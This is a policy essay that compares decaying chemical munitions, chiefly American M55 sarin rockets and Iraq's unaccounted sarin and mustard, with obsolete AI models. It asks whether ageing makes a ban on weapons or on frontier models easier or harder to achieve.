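# Decaying chemical munitions and obsolete AI models: what ageing does to a ban

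## What decays, what becomes obsolete, and what a ban has to control

An object decays when it physically loses the ability to do what it once did. It becomes obsolete when something better comes along, even if it still works as well as it did when new. Chemical weapons do both, since shells and rockets filled with poison corrode and leak over the decades, and armies lose interest in them. A trained AI model becomes obsolete as newer models surpass it, but it does not decay, because the file that holds it stays the same for as long as someone keeps a good copy.

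Almost every state has joined a treaty banning chemical weapons, and its members have destroyed all the stockpiles they declared. No comparable ban exists for AI models, though researchers have begun to draft rules that would forbid training models beyond a certain level. Such rules would have to deal with models that quickly become obsolete. It isn't obvious whether this makes a ban easier or harder, but chemical disarmament is the closest thing to a long record of banning weapons as they aged.

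### How a chemical munition ages

A chemical munition is a shell, rocket, bomb or mine built to deliver a toxic substance, the chemical agent. Two of the best-known agents are sarin, which attacks the nervous system, and mustard, which blisters the skin and lungs. The agent sits in a metal casing with an explosive charge that breaks the casing open, and rockets also carry propellant. A unitary munition is stored with the finished agent inside. A binary munition holds two less toxic components that combine only in use.

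GAO's *Chemical Weapons* (1994), a review of the American stockpile by the auditors of the US Congress, describes how these parts age. Nerve agents, especially sarin, turn acidic over time. The acid corrodes the casing and sometimes makes small holes through which agent or vapour escapes. The US Army calls such a munition a leaker. Monitoring equipment soon detects a leak that reaches the outside, and crews seal the munition in an airtight container. Nobody can detect an internal leak without taking the munition apart. By then the agent may have reached the explosives, which could make an accidental explosion during handling more likely.

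A munition's propellant ages separately from its chemical agent. Propellant is unstable by nature, so manufacturers add a small amount of stabiliser, which deteriorates over time. When too little remains, the propellant can ignite spontaneously. Temperature and humidity affect how quickly the stabiliser deteriorates, so identical rockets stored at different depots can age differently.

Decay does not make an old munition safe. A National Academies committee that studied the degraded American stockpile reported in *Findings and Recommendations* that the breakdown of mustard in some munitions and containers has produced hydrogen under pressure, which is an explosion hazard for the workers who dismantle them. A munition can therefore become more dangerous to its keepers as it becomes less useful as a weapon, while its owner keeps paying to guard and inspect it.

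### Why a copy of a model does not wear out

An AI model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model behaves. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model, but producing the weights is the expensive part. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes a first stage in which tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips process huge amounts of data for weeks or months to produce a base model. Post-training then refines the base model for particular uses, for instance by rewarding correct answers in mathematics or programming. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

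A frontier model, meaning one of the most capable at a given date, may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, according to Barnett (2026). *The Closing Window*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute paper that gives these figures, is about how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI.

A developer's control over a model depends on who holds the weights. With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights and lets others use the model through a website or a programming interface, so it can watch for abuse, change the safeguards or switch the model off. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, and the developer cannot recall them. There is "no undo button", as the think tank CFG writes in *Beyond the binary*. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts open-weight models only several months behind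 the best closed models.

A correct copy of the weights is identical to the original, and so is a copy of that copy. Disks fail, and the software that runs a model may stop working on newer machines, but the fixes are routine. Whoever keeps the file can copy it to a new disk, compare a short numerical fingerprint of the two versions to catch errors, and update the software. The largest open models take up about one terabyte, by Barnett's figure, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. A depot crew can at best slow the ageing of a shell, whereas someone maintaining a file can prevent any loss at trivial expense, as long as a correct copy survives.

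Unlike an old chemical munition, an old model may even improve. Its owner can give the same base model better post-training, connect it to new tools or let it compute for longer on each problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that recent capability gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use. For that reason, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, recommends that evaluators treat a model's release-day performance as only a starting point and judge open weights by the most that a well-resourced group could get out of them after further training.

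### What the Chemical Weapons Convention requires

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) opened for signature in January 1993 and took effect in April 1997. In the text on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, *Article I* commits each member "never under any circumstances" to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, retain, transfer or use chemical weapons. Members may not make military preparations to use them, help anyone else do what the treaty forbids, or use riot control agents as a method of warfare. They must destroy the chemical weapons they own, any located in places under their control, and any they abandoned on another member's territory, along with their facilities for producing such weapons. A member therefore breaches the treaty by keeping a chemical weapon even if it has no plan to use it, though the treaty has separate provisions for some old munitions.

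By NTI's count in April 2026, 193 states had ratified the convention, one had signed without ratifying and three had done neither. In July 2023 the treaty's inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), confirmed that the last declared stockpile had been destroyed. Its inspectors had by then verified the destruction of 72,304 tonnes (*OPCW confirms*, 2023). That confirmation covered only the weapons that states had declared. In August 2026 inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs in Syria that the former government had never reported (Asharq Al-Awsat, *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons*, 2026).

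The convention controls existing weapons, the means of making new ones, and use. A ban on AI models would have to control the same three things, with copies of weights in place of shells and large clusters of chips in place of factories. It would also have to define what it prohibits. A ban on one named model could succeed completely and still leave everyone free to train another just as capable, while a ban on a capability level would have to cover every model at that level, including those nobody has trained yet.

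### Three quantities

Arguments about old weapons and old models often slide between different senses of "outdated". Three quantities help to keep them apart.

Absolute capability is what a munition or model can do, whatever else exists. For a munition, a rough stand-in is the amount of agent left:

A(t) = A0 × 2^(−t/h)

A0 is the starting amount, t is the time since then, and h is the half-life, the time it takes for half the agent to break down. A model's absolute capability is a constant, C, as long as nobody improves it.

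Relative value is what something is worth to its holder compared with newer alternatives. As the capability of the frontier, F(t), rises and an old model's capability, C, stays fixed, the gap F(t) − C widens and the old model's relative value falls. A model can lose nearly all its commercial value this way without losing any ability. Measuring the gap requires a common scale, and one candidate is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from 39 tests.

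Re-creation cost is the price, at a given date, of building a new model equal to the old one:

K(t) = K0 × 2^(−t/d)

K0 is the original cost, and d is the time it takes for the cost to halve. Chemical weapons also have a re-creation cost, but we shouldn't expect it to follow such a neat curve. In the OPCW's announcement that the last declared stockpile had been destroyed, Director-General Fernando Arias named better production methods and the convergence of chemistry and AI among the developments that would test the treaty.

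The numbers in this example are illustrative and don't describe any actual stockpile or model. Suppose a chemical agent has a half-life of five years, and the cost of a $100 million training run halves every eight months.

| Years elapsed | Agent left | Weights left | Cost of training an equal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | $100 million |
| 2 | 76% | 100% | $12.5 million |
| 5 | 50% | 100% | $0.55 million |
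| 10 | 25% | 100% | about $3,000 |

With a half-life of five years, the stock loses three quarters of its agent in ten years (2^(−10/5) = 0.25 remains), while the weights stay intact. The cost of the training run halves every eight months, so in five years it falls from $100 million to about $0.55 million ($100 million × 2^(−7.5)), which a small company could afford.

Both curves are smoother than the real processes. The National Academies committee warned that sarin can break down slowly for a long time and then deteriorate sharply faster, so a stock that has decayed slowly for decades may not continue to do so. The committee's data on leaks did not yet show any such acceleration. Leaks also depend on the metal as much as on the agent.

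The halving time for training is even less certain. Tadepalli (2026) points out in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that estimates of how fast AI becomes more efficient differ by an order of magnitude. A halving time of eight months, or a 2.8-fold gain per year, matches one well-known estimate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates about 2.1-fold, which would leave the example's training run costing $2.4 million after five years instead of $0.55 million. It also attributes most of the gains to techniques that help mainly in large training runs. If so, someone rebuilding an old capability on a shrinking budget may benefit less than the overall rate suggests. A real project also pays for staff and data as well as computation. The formula is unreliable as far out as ten years, where it gives a cost of $3,000.

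An AI model's relative value and the cost of re-creating it tend to fall together. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places many AI tests on one scale, measures progress in training methods both as less computation for a fixed capability and as more capability for a fixed amount of computation. The first lowers K(t) and the second raises F(t), but the same inventions produce both. Distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's outputs, links the two even more closely, since developers can use each new frontier model to reproduce older abilities cheaply. The link is imperfect, because a company that simply spends ten times as much on its next training run raises the frontier without making the previous model any cheaper to rebuild.

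### Two opposed hypotheses

On one view, obsolescence eases a ban because holders give up what they no longer value. According to the National Academies, for example, the United States declared its M55 nerve-agent rocket obsolete and of no military value in 1982, more than a decade before the CWC opened for signature. Similarly, a company whose customers had all moved to a newer AI model would lose little by deleting the old one and might not fight a law requiring it to do so. Obsolescence would also narrow the regulator's task. Tse and colleagues recommend the heaviest scrutiny for open releases that exceed the closed frontier and only light measures for those well below it, reasoning that a release adds little risk if it offers only what people can already get cheaply elsewhere.

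That last step is open to challenge. An old capability may add little risk because it is already widespread, which makes it harder to prohibit. Tse and colleagues themselves note that comparing each release with what already exists can hide a slow rise in danger, since many small additions can make a large total. A holder who doesn't care about an old model may also never delete it, especially when keeping the file costs almost nothing.

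The opposite view is that obsolescence complicates a ban, because the danger remains while re-creating a dangerous model takes less and less computation. Barnett gives the fullest version of this argument. Many proposals rest on a compute threshold, a legal line set at a certain amount of training computation. If better methods bring a dangerous model under that line, governments must lower it and keep lowering it as methods improve. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Each lowering brings smaller clusters of chips under supervision, and the approach fails altogether if a single consumer graphics card becomes enough to train a dangerous model. Destroying the original model would not help much, because one government could hardly prove to another that it had deleted every copy.

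This second view is weakest where it assumes that the danger stays. A constant C means constant ability, but how much harm that ability can do depends on the defenders. A model that finds flaws in software is less of a threat once its targets have fixed the flaws it can find. In Tse and colleagues' framework, a capability that is intolerable in an unprepared society can be tolerable in a well-prepared one. They add that defenders have to improve faster than open models do and faster than attackers get hold of those models.

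The two hypotheses also concern different people. The first is about the present holder, whose readiness to give up a model depends on its relative value. The second is about everyone else, including newcomers who never owned the old model and for whom the cost of re-creating it matters most. A ban needs the holder to cooperate and a way to stop newcomers, and obsolescence could make one of these easier and the other harder.

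## The American sarin rockets: obsolete, leaking and destroyed

On 7 July 2023, workers at the Blue Grass Army Depot in Kentucky destroyed an M55 rocket containing sarin. It was the last of the chemical weapons that states had declared under the CWC, according to the Department of Defense's *US Completes Chemical Weapons Stockpile Destruction Operations*. The United States had judged the M55 obsolete 41 years earlier. In 1985, Congress ordered the destruction of the old munitions as part of a plan to buy new ones. The rocket is therefore a weaker example than it first appears of the idea that states readily ban weapons they no longer want.

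### How the M55 aged

American factories made the M55 rocket between 1959 and 1965. Each rocket carried about ten pounds of nerve agent, usually sarin and sometimes the slower-evaporating VX, together with a fuse, an explosive charge and some 19 pounds of propellant. The stockpile still held 478,000 of them in 1985, according to *The Unitary Chemical Agent and Munitions Stockpile*, a chapter of a 1994 National Academies study on disposing of the weapons. The Army kept them in earth-covered concrete bunkers called igloos, which typically held 4,000 rockets each, containing about 20 tons of agent.

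The rocket's casing was aluminium, a poor choice for holding an agent that turns acidic. The Academies committee blamed corrosion of the metal for most of the leaks.

Crews could remove the propellant from the Army's other chemical munitions, and in 1994 the Army expected to finish removing it within four years. But the M55's design made it difficult to separate the motor from the warhead, so the rockets stayed whole, with nerve agent, explosive and propellant in one corroding tube.

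### Three decades of leaks

The number of leaks the Army found depended heavily on how it looked for them. The National Academies' *Tracking and Analysis of Stockpile Leakers* divides the records into three periods. Until 1984, inspectors checked whether the munitions were fit for battle, using paper tape that reacted only to fairly high levels of liquid agent. If one rocket leaked, the Army had to declare the whole production lot unserviceable, so a few leaks could take many sound rockets out of military use.

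In 1984 federal hazardous-waste law began to apply to the stockpile, and the Army brought in instruments 8,000 times as sensitive as its old ones. For the next seven years it also opened about 0.0145% of the stockpile's munitions to look for internal leaks. After 1991 it stopped opening munitions and adopted a uniform routine of checking every storage structure at least once a quarter. By then the purpose was to store the weapons safely, and the Army no longer checked whether they would work.

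These changes caused jumps in the data that had little to do with chemistry. The number of recorded leakers due to deterioration rose from 59 in 1983 to 244 in 1984, when the new instruments arrived. The highest annual figure was 516 in 1981, when the Army inspected every munition of one type at its depot in Utah. Many of those leakers had probably been leaking for years.

From 1973 to June 2002 the Army recorded 4,789 leakers:

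| Agent | Items in stockpile | Leakers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarin | 1,546,387 | 3,859 | 0.25% |
| Mustard (H, the crude form) | 77,498 | 360 | 0.46% |
| VX | 497,175 | 273 | 0.05% |
| Mustard (HD, distilled) | 931,945 | 236 | 0.03% |
| Mustard (HT, a mixture) | 270,135 | 61 | 0.02% |

Deterioration caused 4,240 of these leaks. Another 291 came from mishaps such as dropped pallets and poor maintenance, and 211 came from containers in which crews had already sealed a leaking munition. The remaining 47 turned up in sampling programmes.

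Sarin M55s had the most leaks of any munition type, almost as many as all the others combined. At the depot in Anniston, Alabama, 3.07% of the rockets filled with one variety of sarin leaked between 1992 and mid-2002, compared with 0.40% of those filled with another. The varieties differed in purity and in how they were treated at the factory, but the committee thought the reasons for the gap needed more investigation.

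The committee based its finding that leaks were not yet speeding up on the figures from 1992 to 2001, the only ones it trusted for this purpose. The figures for Anniston showed no significant rise. Those for all sites together showed a possible rise, but mainly because of munitions at the Utah depot, which had destroyed all its sarin weapons by March 2002.

The counts also miss most internal leaks. In 1985 the Army estimated from a small sample that 1 to 3% of M55s were leaking internally, which would be roughly 5,000 to 14,000 rockets. Thompson reported in *Time* in the 1990s that the Army feared the number was 10,000.

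Even so, over 99% of the sarin items had no recorded leak after three decades or more in storage. Sarin can break down inside a sound casing, and some of it turned to gel, so the leak count doesn't measure potency. But nobody responsible for these weapons treated them as spent, and the Army was paying to prepare nearby towns for an accidental release. Decay made the M55 unreliable for soldiers long before it made the rocket harmless, and the Army's rule about condemning whole lots lengthened that interval.

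### The fear of self-ignition

Crews could contain leaks, but people were alarmed that a rocket might ignite by itself. The propellant contained nitrocellulose, which slowly decays and gives off heat and nitrogen oxides. The oxides form acids that speed up the decay. The stabiliser captures the oxides before they can do this, but is used up in the process. Once it runs low, the decay accelerates, and a thick block of propellant may generate heat faster than it can lose it.

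The M55's propellant contained about 1.8% stabiliser when it left the factory. Army rules called for closer surveillance when the level fell to 0.5% and immediate disposal at 0.2%. Propellant samples had been known to ignite at or below 0.2%. In one test, the Army filled a storage igloo with rockets containing a harmless substitute for the agent. A small fire inside blew out the door, and some of the rockets flew out.

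No M55 had ever ignited by itself when the Academies committee looked into the matter in 1994, but forecasts of when one might were all over the place. Tests from the time of manufacture implied that the worst lots would fall to 0.5% between 1986 and 1992. Later studies moved the date to 2007, 2008 or 2010. An Army analysis of 1993 was much gloomier. It took the lowest average for any lot in the 1985 samples, 1.31%, subtracted 0.14 points for variation between measurements, and assumed a steady loss of 0.00014976 points a day:

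(1.17 − 0.20) / 0.00014976 ≈ 6,480 days, or 17.7 years

Counting from 1985, a single rocket could in theory ignite by about 2002. That date assumes a rate of loss several times the average rocket's, since the 1985 samples had lost only about 0.2 points in more than two decades. But an average can understate the danger when one bad rocket can set off an igloo, and the committee concluded that the consequences were too serious for so much uncertainty.

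GAO reached a similar conclusion that December. The Army had told Congress that the stockpile was safe to store until 2004, and GAO asked Sandia National Laboratories, whose experts look after ageing nuclear weapons, to check the evidence. The evidence was thin because the Army had taken no propellant from rockets in the field since 1989 and had only one or two samples for some lots. It had never sampled leaking rockets because it considered them too dangerous. Sandia also suspected that sealing leaking rockets in airtight containers might make matters worse by keeping the agent in contact with everything else inside.

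The Army then did much of the missing research. The National Academies' *Autoignition and the M55 Rocket* describes tests on 99 leaking rockets that had spent 11 to 32 years in sealed containers. Pressure had built up in some of the containers, and the propellant had less stabiliser than it would have had without the sarin, so Sandia had been right to worry about leaking rockets. In laboratory experiments, small amounts of sarin sped up the loss of stabiliser only modestly, but the loss accelerated quickly once sarin made up more than about 6% of the propellant.

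Yet this risk was small compared with the risk of a rocket being set off in other ways. At Anniston, the National Academies' *Operational and Risk Implications of Anomalies* puts the chance of self-ignition among the sealed leakers at about 3 in 100,000 a year. The chance that lightning would ignite a rocket there was about 2 in 1,000, some 67 times higher. These estimates are uncertain by about a factor of ten, but an error of that size in either one would still leave lightning the more likely cause. The committee concluded that propellant decay was "only a minor contributor to storage risk".

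Lightning is as dangerous to a new rocket as to an old one, so most of the danger came from keeping nerve agent, explosive and fuel in the same igloo for another year, whatever their condition. Decay mattered mainly because it slowed disposal. Crews had to handle leaking rockets separately and gelled sarin wouldn't drain, so everything else stayed in storage longer.

The reassuring tests came after 1994, so the alarm that year wasn't foolish. But they showed that the M55's reputation as a time bomb, which had started the disposal programme, overstated what ageing had done.

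### Destroying old weapons to make room for new ones

The United States made no unitary chemical agents after 1968. By the early 1980s the Army wanted binary weapons, which are safer to store. A 1983 law, reprinted in the U.S. Code (1994), required the Army to make one serviceable unitary artillery shell permanently useless for each binary shell or bomb it produced.

A National Academies committee recommended in 1984 that the Army destroy its obsolete and unserviceable stocks as soon as possible. In November 1985 Congress went further and ordered the destruction of the entire unitary stockpile by 30 September 1994. This was to happen "in conjunction with the acquisition of binary chemical weapons". If the binary weapons arrived late, the Secretary of Defense could keep up to 10% of the old stockpile past the deadline. The law also barred federal agencies from acquiring lethal chemical munitions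 other than binary ones, except in small quantities for research and intelligence.

Two years later Congress applied the same logic abroad. It declared that American chemical munitions should not leave Europe unless binary ones replaced them at the same time in at least one European NATO member. American policy in the 1980s was therefore to modernise the chemical arsenal, and disarmament was only a way to dispose of the older weapons.

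That policy collapsed within a few years. In June 1990 George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed an agreement to stop making chemical weapons and cut their stocks. In May 1991 Bush promised that once a global treaty took effect, the United States would give up even retaliatory use and destroy all its chemical weapons. Congress deleted the clause linking destruction to binary weapons in October 1992, three months before the CWC opened for signature, but the 1994 Code still contained the exception for late binaries. The binary weapons became waste, and the Army believed it could dispose of them within ten years for $190 million, according to GAO's *Chemical Weapons Disposal*.

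According to the Congressional Research Service (2002), supporters of the treaty postponed a Senate vote on ratification in September 1996 because they weren't sure of winning. The resolution that reached the floor the following April had 33 conditions, 28 of which the White House had accepted.

The Army kept missing its deadlines. Congress moved the original 1994 deadline to 1997, then 1999, then 2004. The treaty set a deadline of April 2007, with one possible extension of up to five years, and the United States missed the extended deadline too. By January 2012 it had eliminated about 90% of the original stockpile, but the depots in Kentucky and Colorado hadn't begun their main destruction campaigns.

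The delay had more to do with disagreement over method than with military reluctance. *Chemical Weapons and Materiel* (Hinton, 1997), GAO testimony to Congress, found general agreement that the weapons should be destroyed but not on how. The Army wanted to burn them near where they were stored. Many residents feared the incinerators, states added environmental requirements, and permits took longer than planned. Congress ordered research into other methods and in 1996 blocked construction money for Kentucky and Colorado until it had a report on the alternatives.

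Waiting made the last rockets harder to destroy. In 2022, operators in Kentucky were finding badly corroded rockets and cracked explosive charges, according to the Department of Defense's *Selected Acquisition Report* (2022). They planned a separate process for those too risky to send through the main plant. The Kentucky plant eventually destroyed 51,740 sarin M55s, according to PEO ACWA's *Program Executive Office, Assembled Chemical Weapons Alternatives Overview* (2026). PEO ACWA, which ran the programme, expects closing down the two sites to take until fiscal year 2028.

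### What it cost to keep them and to destroy them

GAO reported in *The Army's Program To Assure the Security and Safety of the Chemical Munitions Stockpile* that in the early 1980s guards patrolled the weapons' storage areas at all hours, each bunker had electronic alarms, and people who needed regular access had to pass a reliability programme. It said that meeting the security rules had cost "millions of dollars".

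Preparing nearby communities for an accident cost far more. The Army spent over $300 million on this between 1988 and 1995, according to GAO. By 1997 it expected the total cost to reach $1.03 billion, nine times the first estimate. Local authorities still lacked basic items such as sirens and protective equipment.

Destruction cost more again, and the estimates climbed as the deadline receded. These figures come from GAO and Hinton:

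| Year of estimate | Cost of destroying the stockpile | Planned completion |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | $1.7 billion | 1994 |
| 1991 | $6.5 billion | 1999 |
| 1994 | $8.5 billion | 2004 |
| 1997 | $12.4 billion | 2004 |

GAO found that in 2001 the Department of Defense raised its estimate for the chemical demilitarisation programme to $24 billion, from $15 billion three years before. The department's 2022 figure for just the last two sites, in Kentucky and Colorado, was $14.3 billion, including the construction and closure of the plants. The two sites had 3,136 tons of agent between them, so the cost was about $4.6 million a ton.

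Guarding the weapons for another year was probably cheaper than destroying them, but storage remained expensive and dangerous for as long as they existed. People living near the depots also had reasons to want the weapons gone, even if they disliked the incinerators. This pressure would have existed without any treaty. The owner of an old AI model faces no such pressure, because storing the weights costs next to nothing.

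### Did the United States ban what it no longer valued?

Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth set out a general version of the argument from military value in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), written for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. They argue that whether states want a ban depends on how a weapon's perceived military value compares with its perceived horribleness. Whether a ban can work depends on other factors, such as how clear the rule is, whether states can check compliance, and how few countries have to agree. On this view, a weapon that loses military value becomes easier to ban even if nobody finds it more horrible.

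In *Why Don't We Use Chemical Weapons Anymore?* (2020), the historian Bret Devereaux argues that modern mobile armies get better results from high explosives than from chemical weapons, so the strongest states gave up very little when they banned them.

Richard Price, a political scientist, thinks military usefulness explains much less than this. Many new weapons have seemed barbaric at first and then become normal. In *A Genealogy of the Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1995), Price asks why gas did not, and looks for the answer in the history of the prohibition itself. States at the Hague conference of 1899 renounced shells designed to spread poisonous gas before anyone had proved such shells in battle, so disappointment with how they performed can hardly have been the reason.

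Some rivals to Price's account also don't rely on gas being useless. Jeffrey Legro's *Cooperation under Fire* (1995) explains the restraint of the Second World War largely by the cultures of the armed forces, which had planned for other kinds of fighting and saw gas as a distraction.

The M55 supports Scharre and Lamberth less than it first seems to. The United States had lost interest in a particular rocket, but it still wanted to be able to fight with nerve agents and was prepared to pay for new munitions to replace the obsolete ones. The binary programme is therefore the main evidence against reading the 1985 law as a case of a state renouncing what it no longer valued.

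The best reply is that the United States abandoned the replacement too, before the treaty existed. By January 1993 it was giving up every kind of chemical weapon, including newly made binary ones. The argument from military value therefore survives, but in a form that has nothing to do with ageing, since the binary weapons didn't leak and nothing better had superseded them. American leaders had either come to see all chemical warfare as less useful as the Soviet threat faded, or decided that denying it to other countries was worth more than keeping it. Both motives favoured giving up the weapons in 1991, and we can't tell from the decisions alone which mattered more.

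Scharre and Lamberth's test can therefore give opposite results for a single munition or AI model and for the class it belongs to. A company that retires a model because it has trained a better one is in the same position as the United States in 1985. It may still oppose a law against models as capable as the old one, because the law would also cover its new model.

The Senate's hesitation also suggests that a weapon's lack of value is not enough to make a ban easy. By March 1997, as Hinton told Congress, American law already required the destruction of the stockpile whether or not the Senate approved the treaty. Ratification would not make the country give up any weapon it planned to keep. Opponents worried mostly that other countries might cheat or refuse to join, a concern that remained even though America's own rockets were worthless.

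## Iraq's sarin and mustard: what decay did to inspection

Unlike the US Army, which could open a storage igloo and look at its rockets, United Nations inspectors in Iraq had to judge the condition of weapons they couldn't find. They therefore used what chemists knew about ageing agents as evidence, which worked well for sarin and much less well for mustard.

In April 1991, after the Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its chemical weapons for destruction under international supervision. Iraq handed over many of them, but that summer it secretly destroyed others. It later said it had destroyed most of the records as well. UNSCOM, the first UN inspectorate, spent years trying to match the weapons Iraq had made against those it had used or destroyed, and left in December 1998. Its successor, UNMOVIC, began inspections in November 2002 and withdrew in March 2003, shortly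 before the American-led invasion.

### Poor sarin and durable mustard

Iraq declared that it had made 3,950 tonnes of chemical agents between 1982 and 1990. According to UNMOVIC's *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003), 2,850 tonnes of this was mustard and 795 tonnes was sarin or cyclosarin, a closely related nerve agent.

*IZ Chemical Munitions*, a declassified message from the US Defense Intelligence Agency, puts the purity of Iraq's sarin at 20 to 50%, compared with 90% for sarin made in a laboratory. The agency blamed impure ingredients and poor control of the process. It concluded that all of Iraq's unitary agents, including mustard, had a limited shelf life.

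UNSCOM later found Iraqi documents that confirmed this for sarin. Its purity averaged less than 60%, and within 3 to 12 months of production it fell below 40%, the lowest level that Iraq's own quality controllers accepted. Iraq had filled its sarin rockets for immediate use. This was adequate during the war with Iran, when Iraqi forces used some 101,000 chemical munitions, but unsuitable for a peacetime stockpile. When the war ended in August 1988, Iraq's main chemical weapons plant stopped production and worked on purity and stability until April 1990. An annex to the Iraq Survey Group's report, *Al Muthanna Chemical Weapons Complex*, attributes this to the crude agent's poor storage life. Iraq also began filling some bombs with alcohol alone, so that crews could add the other ingredient of sarin just before use.

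The half-life formula gives a rough idea of how much of the old sarin could have survived until 2003. If purity falls from 60% to 40% in 3 to 12 months, the half-life is between about 5 and 20.5 months. Take the longer figure, and suppose that Iraq made the sarin at the end of 1990, about 144 months before UNMOVIC's inspections:

60% × 2^(−144/20.5) ≈ 0.5%

With the shorter half-life, practically no sarin would remain. But real sarin doesn't decay so regularly, and these figures are averages, so an unusually good batch in a sound casing could have lasted much longer.

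The mustard lasted better than the sarin. Iraq had made it with good ingredients and equipment, and its staff had years of practice. UNSCOM's *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives of the Netherlands* (1999) gives the results of tests in April 1998 on a dozen shells that inspectors had recovered from an old storage site. After seven years the mustard was still 94 to 97% pure. UNMOVIC's *A summary of Iraq's chemical and biological munitions* (2004) records that inspectors drilled into ten shells by remote control in February 2003 and again found high-purity mustard, though the shells were by then at least 12 years old.

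These two tests were probably less independent than they look, because both sets of results seem to come from the same group of shells. UNSCOM found 14 mustard shells abandoned at an ammunition depot in 1997, but left Iraq before it could destroy them. In a press statement, the IAEA (2003), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, described what remained as ten shells and four plastic containers of mustard.

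Other Iraqi mustard aged less well. Iraq documented many leaks from aerial bombs, in which the decaying agent had built up pressure. The Iraq Survey Group, which led the American search for weapons after the invasion, noted many log entries from the destruction of mustard shells in 1993 and 1994 in which the agent was recorded as partly polymerised, meaning its molecules had begun to link into larger ones. The Defense Intelligence Agency was wrong to extend its conclusion about sarin to every unitary agent, but inspectors couldn't assume that all the mustard was still in good condition either.

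### Which missing weapons still mattered

By 2003 the gaps in Iraq's accounts included these:

| Missing munitions | Agent they would have held | UNMOVIC's view of their condition |
|---|---|---|
| About 4,800 rocket warheads and 12 bombs | About 40 tonnes of sarin-type agent | Unlikely to be usable |
| 550 artillery shells | A couple of tonnes of mustard | Probably still of military use |
| Up to 450 aerial bombs | About 70 tonnes of mustard | Possibly still usable |

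The true gaps may have been larger. An Iraqi air force document suggested that Iraq had dropped 6,526 fewer chemical bombs on Iran than it had declared. That would leave about 1,000 tonnes of agent, mostly mustard, unexplained. Iraq replied that the document left out three airbases whose records had been destroyed in 1991.

Iraq first used decay as a defence in the argument over the 550 shells. It told UNSCOM that it had lost the shells shortly after the Gulf War and saw no need to account for them, because the agent would have degraded long ago. The 1998 samples refuted the claim about decay. UNSCOM concluded that the missing shells would be ready for combat and that Iraq still had to explain what had happened to them.

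The argument was much stronger for nerve agents, and it became part of the dispute over Iraq's weapons in 2002 and 2003. People who doubted that Iraq was still dangerous could point out that any sarin left from before 1991 would be useless by then. An openDemocracy article made this case after the invasion and added that even the mustard would have done little against armoured and protected troops. UNMOVIC had already accepted the main point about sarin in March 2003.

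In its public assessment of October 2002, *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs*, the CIA judged that Iraq had begun making chemical agents again, probably including mustard, sarin, cyclosarin and VX, and that their storage life had "probably" improved. If so, the age of the old sarin hardly mattered, because decay limits how long agents could remain a threat only if they were made before a known date.

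The assessment's evidence was weaker than its tone suggested. It inferred a stockpile partly from gaps in Iraq's accounts, but those gaps concerned weapons from before 1991, so they were very weak evidence of usable sarin. UNMOVIC thought Iraq might be able to make storable sarin if it had improved its methods, but its inspectors had seen no sign of the precursor chemicals needed to make it.

VX was the hardest case because its storage life depended so much on how Iraq had made it. VX made by the quicker of two methods stayed usable for only about one to eight weeks. The longer method gave a purer product which, with a stabiliser, could still have been usable in 2003. Iraq was known to have used the longer method only in laboratory and pilot equipment, and said it had never tried to stabilise the result. But UNSCOM had found traces of a VX stabiliser at a dump site, spread widely enough to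 suggest that Iraq had used far more than the few grams it admitted. In February 2003 Iraq offered to measure how much VX it had poured away there. UNMOVIC replied that it needed to know whether Iraq had made VX that would keep, rather than how much it had dumped.

A simple calculation shows why the condition of a missing weapon can matter more than the number missing. The expected number of usable munitions is:

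U = N × p × s

N is the number of missing munitions, p is the chance that each still exists, and s is the chance that a surviving one still works. Suppose, for illustration, that p is 50% for both the sarin rockets and the mustard shells, and that s is 1% for the rockets and 90% for the shells. About 24 of the 4,800 missing rockets would then be usable, compared with about 248 of the 550 missing shells. There would be about ten times as many usable shells as usable rockets, even though almost nine times as many rockets were missing.

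UNMOVIC's requests to Iraq fit this reasoning. For mustard, it asked Iraq to present the missing shells and bombs or give credible evidence that it had destroyed them. In its chapter on sarin, it asked for precursors, documents and details of binary designs, but made no request about the old rockets. Decay had reduced the need for proof that they had been destroyed.

UNMOVIC never resolved the discrepancy over the 550 shells. In March 2003 an Iraqi commission suggested that it came from approximations in the accounts, and UNMOVIC was still planning to review this explanation when it withdrew that month. The shells were a small part of Iraq's old arsenal, equal to about 1% of the 54,000 or more it said it had fired during the war with Iran. UNSCOM had pursued them partly to test Iraq's honesty, since a satisfactory answer would have made Iraq's other claims of lost weapons easier to believe.

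Decay also destroyed evidence that might have cleared Iraq. At the places where Iraq said it had dumped VX, UNSCOM's samples showed that VX had been there but not how much, so Iraq would have struggled to prove its figures even if they were true. Laboratory tests also found breakdown products of VX on fragments of missile warheads, which was evidence against Iraq's claim that it had never put VX in a warhead. Later tests were less clear. Two laboratories found no trace of nerve agent, and a third found a chemical that could have come from something else.

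### What turned up after the invasion

The Iraq Survey Group's *Comprehensive Report of the Special Advisor to the DCI on Iraq's WMD* (2004) concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991 and found no credible sign that it had made chemical munitions since. The CIA's claim of renewed production was therefore wrong, and the idea of a large hidden stockpile seems to have been wrong too.

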